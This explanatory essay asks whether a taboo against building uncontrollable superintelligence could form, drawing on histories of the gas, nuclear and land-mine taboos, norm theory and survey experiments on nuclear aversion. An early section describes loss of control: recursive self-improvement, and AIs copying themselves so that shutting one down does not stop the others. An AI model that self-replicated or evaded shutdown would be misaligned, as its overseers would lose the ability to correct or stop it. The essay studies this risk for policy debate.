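# Whether a taboo against building uncontrollable superintelligence could form

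## What would a taboo against building superintelligence be?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It does not yet exist, and people disagree about whether anyone should try to build it. Those who want to prevent it usually propose laws and treaties. Under a taboo, by contrast, the scientists, executives and officials who could build an uncontrollable superintelligence would think it disgraceful to do so and would be embarrassed even to suggest it, much as many governments now feel about using a nuclear weapon first.

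Scholars of international relations have studied prohibitions of this kind for several decades, mostly those on weapons. They use "norm", "taboo" and "stigma" in a stricter sense than in everyday speech, and they disagree about how much any of the three can restrain the pursuit of power.

### Superintelligence and the loss of control

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) distinguish superintelligence from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence would be far more capable, perhaps as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. In a 2023 survey they cite, 2,778 experts gave an even chance that AI could outperform humans on nearly all tasks by 2047, and many researchers now expect AGI within a decade. Drafters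 of laws and treaties set different thresholds for superintelligence.

A system is uncontrollable if people could not reliably correct it, contain it or shut it down. A system that outperforms every human might still be controllable, and a much weaker one might not be. Many objectors are concerned about systems that are both superintelligent and uncontrollable. The signatories of the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, quoted in *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), asked for a prohibition until there was both strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development "will be done safely and controllably".

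Two further ideas, recursive self-improvement and the "intelligence explosion", explain why people fear that control could fail quickly. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build more capable successors with less and less human involvement. An AI system helps engineers design the next one, which is better at AI research and contributes more to the one after it. Gains in software may meanwhile combine with better chips and faster ways of making them. An intelligence explosion is the runaway version of this process. Rendall and colleagues think the large role of AI coding agents in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of recursive self-improvement, though they also cite critics of the whole hypothesis and allow that superintelligence might develop slowly enough for societies to adapt.

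Self-replication means that an AI system copies itself onto other computers without a person doing it. Rendall and colleagues remark that this ability could let AIs become far more numerous than humans, as well as more powerful. It also makes AIs harder to control, because an operator who shuts down one copy has not shut down the others.

### Norms, taboos and stigma

Most scholars follow *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) in defining a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". *What Isn't a Norm?* (Jurkovich, 2019) breaks this into three parts, which are a sense of "ought", a specified actor, and a specific action that others expect of that actor. Something that lacks any of these parts is not a norm. Many American adults drink coffee in the morning, but nobody reproaches those who abstain, so this is only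 a habit. "Nobody should have to live on the streets" is a moral principle, but it doesn't specify who has to act, so people have nobody to shame.

By this test, "superintelligence ought not to exist" is a moral principle. "AI developers ought not to build superintelligence" has the form of a norm, and would become one if a community shared it and criticized developers who ignored it. Jurkovich also distinguishes norms from standards for conduct that people are praised for but not blamed for failing to do, such as giving to charity. If one company abandoned superintelligence research and was widely praised, while its competitors continued without criticism, the praise would be evidence that people admired a generous act, but not that a norm existed.

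A taboo is a norm so strong that people see breaking it, or even openly considering it, as shameful and not merely unwise. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, a study of how the nuclear taboo arose, Tannenwald (2005) describes a taboo as an especially forceful prohibition that protects people from behaviour they regard as dangerous. It typically concerns something that is "not done, not said, or not touched". She adds that the nuclear taboo has a bright line, a boundary simple enough that everyone can tell when someone has crossed it. Stigma is the disgrace people attach to an object, an activity or those who take part in it. It comes in degrees, and an activity can be heavily stigmatized while many people still do it.

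Parking in New York shows how a mere ban differs from all this. Until late 2002 diplomatic immunity shielded United Nations diplomats from having to pay parking fines. Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, found that between November 1997 and the end of 2002 the diplomats ran up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets, worth over $18 million. Then the city gained the power to strip official plates from cars with several unpaid violations, and violations fell by about 98 per cent. For most of these drivers the rule had force only when someone enforced it. (Not for all. Diplomats from countries with little corruption, such as Norway, behaved remarkably well with no penalty in sight, although their violations too tended to increase the longer they stayed in the city.)

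Now suppose that one of those diplomats suggests over lunch that a colleague who is short of money should sell a child. The suggestion alone would disgrace him in the eyes of the others, regardless of any fine for selling a child. He would have kept it to himself if he had known how they would react.

Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues studied this second kind of reaction in experiments. They found that people responded to proposals to put a price on sacred values with moral outrage and with efforts to reaffirm their own decency ("cleansing"). In another experiment, Christian fundamentalists reacted the same way after merely contemplating heretical alternatives to Biblical stories. But *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock 2003) reports that people often go along with a forbidden exchange once someone redescribes it as routine, or as a tragic choice between two sacred things. Someone proposing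 to build superintelligence might use either description.

### Two schools of thought about why states hold back

Constructivism is the school of international relations that explains state behaviour partly by shared ideas, norms and identities. On this view, a government's interests depend not only on its geography and arsenal but also on what kind of state its leaders think it is and what they think such states do. Under what constructivists call a "logic of appropriateness", leaders ask what someone in their position ought to do, as well as what would benefit their country. Tannenwald applies this to the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. She argues that people had to draw and then defend that line, because the technology did not determine where it lay or whether there should be one. A constructivist would expect the same of any line between acceptable and shameful AI.

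Realism is the school that explains state behaviour mainly by power, security and rivalry. Tannenwald writes that traditional realists would doubt that a nuclear taboo exists at all. They attribute the restraint of nuclear states to prudence, and would trace any tradition of restraint to the interests of the strongest powers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI. It argues that states have long pursued weapons that could give them a decisive advantage, and that a country with sole possession of superintelligence might overwhelm others as the Conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. A realist who saw governments choose not to build superintelligence would look for a fear that explained it, such as fear of retaliation or of losing control of the system. The two schools overlap. Hans Morgenthau, a founding realist, wrote at length about the limits that morality and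 law place on power, and Tannenwald's own explanation includes Cold War power politics.

### How a norm spreads

Finnemore and Sikkink concede that constructivist theory has been better at explaining why norms stay stable than why they change. To explain change, they describe a "life cycle" of three stages.

In the emergence stage, committed individuals and organisations, whom Finnemore and Sikkink call norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade governments that something people regard as natural is wrong. The norm reaches a tipping point if the entrepreneurs win over a critical mass of states, which Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively put at about a third. They add that some states matter far more than others, above all those without which the norm could not achieve its purpose. In the next stage, the norm cascade, the norm spreads fast because enough actors have adopted it to put pressure on the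 rest. Governments now join even without a movement at home demanding it, because they want legitimacy, want to belong, or want others to think well of them. In the last stage, internalization, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it.

Votes for women are their main example. The Seneca Falls Conference, an early meeting on women's rights, was held in 1848. It took until 1930 for twenty countries to grant women the vote, and about forty-eight more did so over the next twenty years.

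Many norms never reach a tipping point, as Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge. In *Norms*, a short survey of the field, Dal Mastio and Panizza (2026) describe a move away from linear cascade models towards studies of how norms coexist, compete and sometimes die. They also report research on autonomous weapons in which norms grew out of developing, testing and deploying the weapons, without public debate. Engineers' everyday work can therefore settle what seems appropriate before campaigners have made their case. The three-stage model is also harder to apply to advanced AI because it mostly concerns states, whereas private companies do much of the work.

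### Four things that stigma could attach to

People could disapprove of using a technology, possessing it, developing it, or racing to develop it. In practice, a taboo on one of these doesn't always cover the others. The nuclear taboo that Tannenwald describes concerns use. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, most states may not acquire the weapons, but five may keep them pending disarmament and may prepare to use them, so the treaty treats possession differently depending on the state. Some writers want taboos on particular uses of AI. Schneider's *A case for AI taboos* proposes making it extremely embarrassing to promote a project with fewer than two provably human participants. Someone could accept every taboo of that sort and still not object to building superintelligence.

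A stigma on development would apply to creating the system, whatever its makers meant to do with it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have each party promise in Article I not to "develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy" superintelligence. The draft covers development because a system beyond human control, unlike a bomb, could do harm without anyone deciding to use it. Disapproval of its use might therefore come too late to prevent the harm.

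A taboo against racing would be narrower still. A person might accept slow, cooperative work towards superintelligence and still find it shameful to hurry to beat a rival. Rendall and colleagues object chiefly to the hurry. They think a race between the United States and China would risk defeat by the rival, war, and the loss of human control, because competitors would cut back on safety. A stigma on racing might not discourage people from eventually building superintelligence, and might even make building it more respectable.

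### What would count as evidence

Tannenwald insists that the taboo is the belief about the behaviour, not the behaviour itself. Nobody has built superintelligence, so everyone currently complies, even those trying hardest to build it. How people talk about building it and what happens to those who try are better evidence of a taboo. Four markers are useful.

One sign of a taboo is that people don't mention the option. Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin (2007), in *What's bad is easy*, observe that some decisions are so repugnant that people refuse to choose at all. A fully internalized norm leaves little trace in debate because nobody raises the alternative. People may also be silent because they don't know about the option or aren't interested in it, so silence is evidence of a taboo only where people know of the option and could gain from it. An open proposal is evidence against a taboo.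 In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in its annual report a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

People who feel the force of a taboo also deny or conceal their violations of it. The diplomats in New York, by contrast, parked illegally in plain view and left a paper trail. But secrecy can have other motives, and companies routinely hide research from competitors. Concealment is most informative about a taboo when the act is legal and disclosure would harm only the violator's reputation.

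Scholars disagree about whether justifying an act when accused is a marker of a norm. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that norms prompt justifications, and that the United States acknowledged an emerging norm against land mines when it explained why it had to keep using them in South Korea. *Indeterminacy, Uncertain Contexts and the Dual Nature of Norms*, an essay on the world politics blog Duck of Minerva, adds that governments that reject a norm almost always explain why, and in doing so help to settle its meaning. Jurkovich counters that verbal justification is neither necessary nor sufficient for a norm to exist, because people also use moral language about good deeds that no one requires of them. Her objection seems strongest against praise and self-congratulation. An excuse made in response to an accusation is harder to dismiss, because someone has already treated the act as wrong.

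For Jurkovich, the decisive evidence is how others respond to a violation, whether by shaming the violator or imposing some other social penalty. Punishment alone doesn't show a taboo. In the parking case, New York took away licence plates, but people may not have thought any worse of the drivers. Her own example is illegal film streaming in the United States, which students in her college dormitory did without losing standing. Punishment counts as evidence when it expresses disapproval, especially when it comes from people with no legal duty to punish.

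Scholars have no agreed formula for combining these signs into a measure of strength. *Norms* reports one scheme with four indicators: acceptance in treaties and public statements, the reactions of third parties to violations, compliance, and the building of the norm into institutions. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) finds that scholars using different concepts in their assessments have often reached competing conclusions. For example, a law against superintelligence would score well on the first indicator even if engineers thought breaking it was no more serious than breaking a parking rule.

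### A strong and a weak form of the question

A strong taboo against building uncontrollable superintelligence would ensure that no one builds it. A weak one would impose real social penalties on those who build it or announce that they intend to. Researchers might lose the respect of colleagues, companies might find it harder to hire or raise money, and ministers might have to defend themselves for funding the work. *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI*, an essay on an internet forum, concerns the weak kind of effect, since a backlash could slow research without stopping it.

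The strong and weak forms set very different standards. A norm can succeed by ordinary measures despite holdouts. The norm against land mines, for example, spread quickly although the United States refused to join the treaty. The drafters of the 2025 agreement note that the NPT works to contain a threat that already exists, and that it generally gets credit for limiting the number of nuclear states, even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired the weapons. Their own treaty would have to prevent a threat from ever existing. If one uncontrollable system were enough to cause the catastrophe, a single determined violator would defeat the strong form, while the weak form could survive several.

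The absence of superintelligence also would not prove that a taboo had formed. Builders might fail for technical reasons, governments might deter one another, or inspectors might catch every attempt. The strong form requires that at least some of those who can build superintelligence and stand to gain from it hold back because they, or the people whose opinion they value, think building it is shameful.

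## How did some weapons become taboo?

Armies usually keep a new weapon, even if it shocks people at first. They improve it and learn where it is useful, and in time people stop remarking on it. In the 1950s American leaders expected this to happen to the atomic bomb. Tannenwald recounts that Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted in 1956 that the whole world would accept its use as soon as people could get hold of it. Poison gas, nuclear weapons and anti-personnel land mines are exceptions, and scholars have reconstructed in some detail how each came to be condemned.

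### Poison gas

Governments banned gas shells before anyone had developed them. According to EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament eLearning's *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons*, Russia, an agrarian country, convened a peace conference at The Hague in 1899 because it feared what industry would do to armaments. The conference did not limit armaments, but the states that joined one of its declarations promised not to use "projectiles the object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases" (quoted in NDU Press, 2020). The promise applied only in wars among those states, and lapsed if any other state joined the fighting.

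In *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* (1995), the political scientist Richard Price tries to explain how gas alone, among countless new weapons, came to carry a moral stigma. His method, genealogy, comes from Nietzsche and Foucault. It traces the accidents and struggles behind a moral rule without assuming that the rule arose for the purpose it now serves. The 1899 ban on gas was partly such an accident. Price explains in *The World's Red Line* (2013) that the delegates wanted something to show for a grand conference, and it was easy to give up a weapon that nobody yet had. The American delegation refused, and one member of the American commission complained of a disposition "to attach odium" to its position. Price reads this complaint as an early sign of a norm.

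The same conference banned poison and poisoned weapons with no real discussion, because everyone already took that rule for granted. The horror of gas may come from an older, even instinctive, horror of poison. *Poison Weapons Taboo* reports that Michael Mandelbaum suggested in 1981 that evolution had given people an "inbred aversion to toxic substances". Price disagrees. He thinks that authorities outlawed poison because they had no defence against it in struggles for power. The reactions of First World War soldiers to gas give him some support, since they differed widely and an instinct should have produced more agreement. Wilfred Owen wrote a poem about the horrors of gas, but the soldiers in *All Quiet on the Western Front* dread tanks more, and in 1926 the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, called gas one of the most humane weapons of the war.

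The Hague ban did not prevent gas warfare in the First World War, and the norm could easily have ended there. The ban covered projectiles, but in April 1915 German troops released chlorine from cylinders instead. Germany defended the attack as no crueller than shattering men with artillery. According to The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament, armies were releasing gas every day by the end of the war.

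The taboo against chemical weapons revived partly because of lobbying by groups with an interest in the weapons. After the First World War, chemical manufacturers in the United States and Britain wanted protective tariffs, and the armies' gas departments wanted to avoid being closed in peacetime. Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, describe how both lobbied with wildly exaggerated accounts of what gas would do in the next war. Opponents of gas made similar claims. The lobbying frightened people so much that it led to new efforts to prohibit gas.

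At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised governments to treat gas like any other weapon and forbid its use only against cities and other large groups of civilians. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, pushed through an absolute ban on first use instead. He would have accepted the weaker rule if the delegates had resisted strongly, but they thought the ban only repeated earlier ones and wouldn't stop anyone from preparing for gas warfare. The Washington treaty never came into effect, but diplomats based the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits chemical and bacteriological warfare, on its gas clause. The Trench's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025) counts 146 parties to the Protocol. It did not forbid states to acquire or stockpile the weapons, and most states reserved the right to retaliate, so in practice they promised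 only not to use gas first.

Hughes's absolute rule seems to have lasted better than the experts' graded one would have. Under the graded rule, any accusation would have depended on who was hit, so armies could have kept firing gas at soldiers, giving the public time to get used to it. The absolute rule made any first use a breach. Price points out that between the wars people condemned other weapons when armies used them in particular ways, such as against the shipwrecked, but argued about gas whenever anyone used it. High explosive had a graded rule, since the laws of war protected civilians from it, yet air forces destroyed whole cities in the Second World War. This is only one comparison, and bombing was also more useful to the armies of the time than gas.

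Historians usually give several reasons why the armies of the Second World War didn't use gas against each other, including fear of retaliation, public abhorrence and lack of preparation. Price and Tannenwald add that legal and moral opposition had helped to keep the armies unprepared. They also note that the United States did not gas Japanese troops in caves and tunnels, where gas would have been very effective and Japan could not have replied in kind. People later treated this restraint as evidence that gas was immoral. At a US Senate hearing in 1990 on Iraq's use of gas, speakers argued that gas must be reprehensible since even Hitler had not used it in battle, though nobody present knew why he hadn't.

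The taboo against gas weapons rested mostly on an earlier rule, the 1899 Hague ban on gas shells. The Versailles Treaty cited an existing prohibition, the Washington delegates cited Versailles and The Hague, and the Geneva Protocol built on Washington. Price and Tannenwald doubt that governments would have agreed to any of the interwar bans without the 1899 one. This precedent is encouraging for anyone who wants to stigmatize a technology before it exists. But the 1899 delegates agreed because they thought gas shells were unimportant, and few governments think that about superintelligence.

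### Nuclear weapons

In 1945 the atomic bomb carried no particular stigma. About 86 per cent of Americans surveyed shortly after the war approved of its use on Japan. The firebombing of Tokyo that March had killed between 80,000 and 100,000 people, at least as many as died immediately at Hiroshima, and most American leaders saw the new weapon as a continuation of the same campaign. Tannenwald argues that there were precedents for treating the bomb either as a bigger conventional bomb or like gas. The Franck report, written by a group of atomic scientists in June 1945, had predicted that "public opinion would disapprove" of the bomb as it did of gas. American officials were uneasy about the comparison, and the War Department and General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, played down the evidence of radiation sickness in Japan.

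President Truman made it easier for people to see the bomb as different from other weapons. He told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible, and in 1946 he gave custody of the weapons to a civilian commission instead of the military. In August 1948 a United Nations commission gave the difference a name when it defined "weapons of mass destruction" to include atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. Chance played a part here too, since Vannevar Bush, the American official who drafted the phrase that led to this category, later wrote that he had mainly been thinking of biological weapons.

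Cold War rivalry helped spread the idea that using nuclear weapons was unacceptable. The Soviet Union repeatedly proposed banning their use while it was building its own bomb, and a communist-led council launched the Stockholm petition of 1950, which 500 million people signed. Tannenwald calls this normative power politics, in which a state tries to discredit a weapon that gives its adversary an advantage. The United States saw the proposals as propaganda but still felt obliged to join disarmament talks to look legitimate, and the talks kept the argument going.

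A mass movement followed the first American hydrogen bomb test of 1954. Atmospheric tests were spreading fallout around the world, and scientists had found radioactive strontium-90 in milk products. Groups such as the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament in Britain marched, petitioned and sailed into test zones. In Tannenwald's account, their most important achievement was to change how many people saw nuclear weapons, from very large explosives to something insidious, closer to poison. By the mid-1950s most Americans polled opposed using nuclear weapons first.

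The American government tried to weaken the taboo against nuclear weapons. In 1953 the State Department wanted to "reduce the moral stigma" on them, and that October Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the National Security Council that "we must manage to remove the taboo". For several years he argued in speeches that the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons was false, while the armed forces built smaller nuclear weapons into their plans. Western governments also kept peace groups under surveillance and withheld information about radiation. By 1957 Dulles conceded that world opinion wasn't ready to accept the use of nuclear weapons. He said that if the United States used them in a local war, others would see it as a ruthless military power, as they had once seen Germany.

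Dulles had no reason to flatter the protesters in a private meeting, so his remarks are good evidence that officials felt a constraint. But the dates don't fit neatly with Tannenwald's emphasis on the movement, because Dulles was already complaining of a taboo in October 1953, some months before the hydrogen bomb test that set off the largest protests. Truman's decisions, the category of 1948 and the non-use of the bomb in Korea must have helped establish the taboo early on, and the movement seems to have made it impossible to undo. Dulles and President Eisenhower did not share the taboo themselves but obeyed it because other people held it.

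In the 1960s the taboo became part of ordinary policy. Newly independent and other nonaligned states gained a majority in the UN General Assembly, and from 1961 they passed resolutions that equated the use of nuclear weapons with crimes against humanity. The Cuban missile crisis persuaded both superpowers that neither could win a nuclear war. Dean Rusk, secretary of state under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, later wrote that if the United States had used the bomb, "we would have worn the mark of Cain for generations to come". Officials also began to reject small exceptions to the taboo. In 1974 the United States abandoned a programme to use nuclear explosions for industrial purposes, partly because it interfered with arms control. Thomas Schelling, the strategist and economist, thought the decisive objection was that harmless nuclear explosions would accustom the world to nuclear explosions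 in general. A similar worry blocked the neutron bomb in 1977–78. Opponents feared that this small warhead, with less blast and more radiation, would make nuclear war seem more acceptable.

*The Nuclear Taboo*, a 1999 article by Tannenwald, distinguishes three effects a norm can have. A regulative effect constrains what people do, in this case through the injunction against using nuclear weapons first. A constitutive effect shapes the categories and identities people think with. The nuclear taboo helped to define "weapons of mass destruction" as a class, and it became part of what governments mean when they call a state civilized. A permissive effect, often unintended, shields some things from criticism by drawing attention to another. The nuclear taboo may have made conventional weapons look more acceptable than they should. In Vietnam, for instance, the United States never used a nuclear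 weapon but dropped conventional bombs with the tonnage of dozens of Hiroshima bombs.

Some scholars explain this restraint without a taboo, usually by deterrence. Deterrence accounts well for the superpowers' restraint towards each other after the late 1950s, but it doesn't explain why the United States held back when nobody could retaliate effectively, or why Britain didn't use nuclear weapons against Argentina in the Falklands. Realists attribute non-use to prudence. Scott Sagan adds that leaders feared setting a precedent others would follow, and he calls non-use a "tradition" instead of a taboo. Tannenwald replies that leaders themselves spoke of a taboo and of an obligation. She claims only that the taboo is a necessary part of the explanation, alongside deterrence and luck. On this evidence, the condition that mattered most was that nuclear weapons were seen as a separate category,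 which the antinuclear movement and the nonaligned states then defended by shaming anyone who tried to blur it.

### Land mines

Armies had long treated anti-personnel mines as standard equipment, and mines were neither as novel as gas had been nor as destructive as nuclear weapons. In the early 1990s a handful of organisations, including the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, Germany's Medico International and Human Rights Watch, began to discuss a joint campaign for a total ban. In 1997 governments meeting in Ottawa concluded a treaty that forbids states to make, keep or lay anti-personnel mines. About three hundred non-governmental organisations attended the conference, according to *The Impact of Transnational Civil Society* (Florini, 1998).

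*Reversing the Gun Sights* (Price 1998) identifies four techniques that helped campaigners turn governments against landmines. The campaigners first had to get governments to see mines as a problem at all. They worked through a network across many countries. They also used grafting, which means winning support for a new norm by tying it to an older, accepted one. Finally, they reversed the burden of proof. Critics of an established weapon normally have to show why an army should give it up, but the campaigners kept asking governments to explain why they needed mines. Governments that could not answer convincingly looked bad. Price calls this a transnational version of the Socratic method. Some governments changed position because people within them were persuaded and took up the cause. Others imitated the early adopters because they cared what kind of state they appeared to be.

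Grafting the case against landmines onto an existing norm worked well because almost everyone already accepted that soldiers should not target civilians. A mine can't tell a soldier from a child, and it stays in the ground after the war ends. E-International Relations' *A Bloodless War* adds that the slogan "guns don't kill people, people kill people" is no defence of a mine, because a mine goes off without anyone deciding to fire it. Campaigners against uncontrollable AI could borrow this argument, though they would have no injured survivors to show.

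The campaign against mines could appeal to an older norm against killing civilians and point to visible victims. It might have taken much longer if it had needed to persuade governments that killing civilians was wrong.

### How states respond to a stigma

A government that other states try to shame still has some choice about how to respond. Rebecca Adler-Nissen (2014), in *Stigma Management in International Relations*, adapts the sociologist Erving Goffman's work on stigmatized individuals and describes three strategies. A state may recognize the stigma, accepting that it has done wrong and trying to become normal again, as Germany did after Nazism. It may reject the stigma and deny that it is deviant, as Austria did in 2000 when its European Union partners imposed diplomatic sanctions because a far-right party had joined the government. Or it may treat the stigma as a source of pride and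 condemn its accusers, as Cuba has done with the United States. Adler-Nissen warns that states often disagree about what normal behaviour is, so trying to shame one state can make it a role model for others.

Governments have responded to the stigma on certain weapons by rejecting it or turning it against others. US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles tried to reject it by insisting that nuclear weapons were ordinary ones. Several Arab governments turned it around. They adopted the Western phrase "weapons of mass destruction" and said they would keep the right to chemical weapons until Israel gave up its suspected nuclear arsenal. Price and Tannenwald think this argument strengthened the gas taboo. The governments that used it were attacking other states' weapons and did not claim that using gas was acceptable. Price reports that by 2013 only six states remained outside the Chemical Weapons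 Convention, which bans chemical weapons altogether. Turning the stigma around is probably more dangerous to a taboo when the accused defends the forbidden act itself, for example when a company presents pursuing superintelligence as courageous.

### Conditions that helped

The three histories suggest five conditions.

- People need a recognizable category. The UN definition of 1948 put every nuclear weapon, large or small, in the same class, and Dulles could not get the small ones out of it.
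- It helps to have an older norm to attach to. The mine campaigners relied on the protection of civilians, and the opponents of gas relied on the Hague declaration.
- Victims should be visible, as they were with mines. Imagined victims can sometimes serve instead. Gas had killed few civilians when the public of the 1920s came to fear it as a threat to cities.
- The rule should be absolute. Hughes's ban on all first use of gas gave armies no acceptable way to start using it.
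- Somebody has to be willing to shame. The antinuclear movement and the nonaligned states did this for decades against the wishes of a superpower.

None of these conditions is clearly sufficient. Firebombing had enormous numbers of victims, but no lasting taboo followed. The list is also based on successful campaigns, and a fair test would need to include campaigns that met the same conditions and failed.

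Price and Tannenwald weigh the conditions differently. Price gives most weight to accident and to the way a prohibition, once it exists, becomes its own justification. Tannenwald stresses politics, and her emphasis has changed. In their joint chapter, she and Price wrote that the nuclear taboo arose mainly within the United States and then spread abroad. By 2005 she credited a worldwide movement and the non-nuclear states, and described the American government as largely opposed. *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics* (Krause, 2014) reviews campaigns from land mines to nuclear disarmament and gives a more practical list, which includes uncertainty among policymakers, a chance to reframe the issue, money and well-chosen partners. Uncertainty is not among the five conditions above, but it fits the nuclear case, since American leaders in the late 1940s had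 not yet decided what sort of weapon they had.

Tannenwald also thinks that the bomb's slow spread to other countries gave the taboo time to develop, and that luck mattered. She writes that if Eisenhower had been president before Truman, the taboo might have formed quite differently, or not at all.

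## How well do weapons taboos hold under pressure?

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, although states built about 125,000 warheads over the next seven decades. Tannenwald notes that many reasonable observers expected nuclear use at some point in the Cold War, and Thomas Schelling called the record astonishing when he received the Nobel Prize in economics in 2005. Tannenwald attributes the record partly to a taboo, but fear of retaliation or a lack of suitable targets might have produced it without one. In that case, the nuclear example would provide little evidence on whether stigma could stop anyone from building superintelligence.

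### Rival explanations of nuclear restraint

Realists usually explain the non-use of nuclear weapons first by deterrence. Deterrence doesn't explain restraint towards countries that could not retaliate, such as Argentina in the Falklands War. Realists can still explain some of these cases, such as North Vietnam, which had the nuclear-armed Soviet Union as a patron.

The second realist explanation is that nuclear weapons are less useful in war than they look. They contaminate ground that an army may want to cross or occupy, and troops who spread out make a poor target. Colin Powell, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff during the Gulf War of 1991, recalled in his memoirs that he had asked for a study of nuclear strikes on Iraqi units in the desert. The study found that seriously damaging a single armoured division would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons, which confirmed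 his doubts about using them on a battlefield. If low usefulness explains the restraint, it should end when a government finds an important target that only a nuclear weapon can destroy.

In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the political scientist T. V. Paul takes a position between the realists and Tannenwald. He argues that governments deter themselves because they know a nuclear strike would have horrendous effects and they would lose their good reputation. Over time, this restraint has become a tradition that carries some obligation. The Strategist's *Hiroshima, Nagasaki and seventy years of nuclear non-use* observes that Tannenwald makes a stronger claim, although even she described the taboo as not yet fully robust.

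The difference between a tradition and a taboo matters when the temptation to use nuclear weapons is large. A leader who worries about reputation can weigh the damage to it against the military gain and may decide to use them, whereas a leader under a taboo would be ashamed to make the comparison. Nuclear states have strategies that call for nuclear use in some circumstances, and their leaders have considered it in several crises, which fits Paul's "tradition" better than Tannenwald's "taboo".

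Reputation is also a kind of interest, so Paul's explanation makes the realist and constructivist schools harder to tell apart. On 30 November 1950, during the Korean War, President Truman told reporters that the atomic bomb was under active consideration and that field commanders would decide on its use. Pauly's *Containing the Atom* (2010) says this was untrue, but the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to plead with Truman not to use the bomb in Korea. A realist would say that Britain was much closer to Soviet bombers than the United States was. A constructivist would reply that an ally's alarm was damaging to Truman only because many people already saw the bomb as different from other weapons. The episode fits both accounts, as do many of the others.

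### Survey experiments

Since 2013, scholars have used experiments to try to separate the explanations. Tannenwald and Paul both think leaders refrain from using nuclear weapons partly because they expect the public to disapprove, so researchers have asked whether the public would disapprove.

Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, gave Americans a story about a possible attack on a terrorist base in Syria. According to Pacific Standard's *How We Learned to Set Aside Our Moral Qualms*, the researchers divided people into groups of about 150. They told every group that a nuclear strike had a 90 per cent chance of destroying the target, but gave the conventional strike a 90, 70 or 45 per cent chance, depending on the group. People preferred the conventional strike when the two were equally effective, but support for the nuclear strike rose dramatically as its advantage grew.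 Most of those who still objected seemed to fear setting a precedent that might lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. Press and colleagues concluded that the public had only a weak aversion to nuclear use, with few of the features of a taboo.

Earlier polls had suggested that Americans' support for the atomic bombing of Japan had fallen sharply. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* reports that by 2015 only 45 per cent still supported Truman's decision. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino suspected that these polls were misleading because none had made respondents choose between Japanese civilians and American soldiers (Stanford News, 2017).

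*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) describes a July 2015 survey of a representative sample of Americans. Respondents read an invented news story in which Iran attacks a US warship and Congress declares war. The president can continue a ground invasion that would kill about 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city and kill about 100,000 civilians. Fifty-six per cent preferred the bomb. In a version where the bomb would kill two million civilians, about 48 per cent still preferred it. In both versions, about 59 per cent said they would approve if the president ordered the strike.

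Another group read that conventional bombs would kill the same 100,000 people, and 67 per cent of them preferred the air strike to the invasion, eleven points more than in the nuclear version. That gap is a rough measure of how much extra aversion the word "nuclear" produced in that story, and it is much smaller than one would expect if nuclear use were unthinkable. In a later exchange, *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, Sagan and Valentino repeated their conclusion that most Americans do not regard first use as taboo when it would save US soldiers. Support did depend on the options, though. A third version added a diplomatic settlement that would leave Iran's supreme leader without political power, and The Journalist's Resource reports that about as many people chose it as chose the nuclear strike, roughly 40 per cent each.

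Americans reason about nuclear weapons much as people in other nuclear-armed democracies do. In *Kettles of Hawks*, a survey experiment in the United States, Britain, France and Israel, Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2022) found that a majority or near-majority in each country would support using nuclear weapons when these worked better than the conventional option. In all four countries, support fell as civilian deaths rose. Israelis were the most hawkish, the French and Americans were about equal, and the British were consistently the least willing to use nuclear weapons or target civilians.

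The newest replication, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026), presented the Iran story to 2,957 American adults in an online survey in September and October 2024. It varied the number of soldiers who would die in the invasion. When the story mentioned no troop deaths, 13.8 per cent preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians. At 40,000 troop deaths, 50 per cent did. For a strike that would kill two million, the figures were 14.8 and 35.9 per cent. More than a fifth chose a nuclear strike even when it would save only 100 soldiers.

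These respondents were not calculating very carefully either. When no more than a few thousand American lives were at risk, they hardly distinguished between killing 100,000 Iranians and killing two million. They were also more willing to use a nuclear strike to save 8,000 soldiers if that cut American losses to zero than if it cut them from 20,000 to 12,000. People who endorsed five or more of eight punitive views, such as support for the death penalty, were almost five times as likely to choose a nuclear strike as those who endorsed one or none. Slovic and colleagues think a prohibition strong enough to count as a taboo would not weaken so steadily as the number of soldiers at risk rises.

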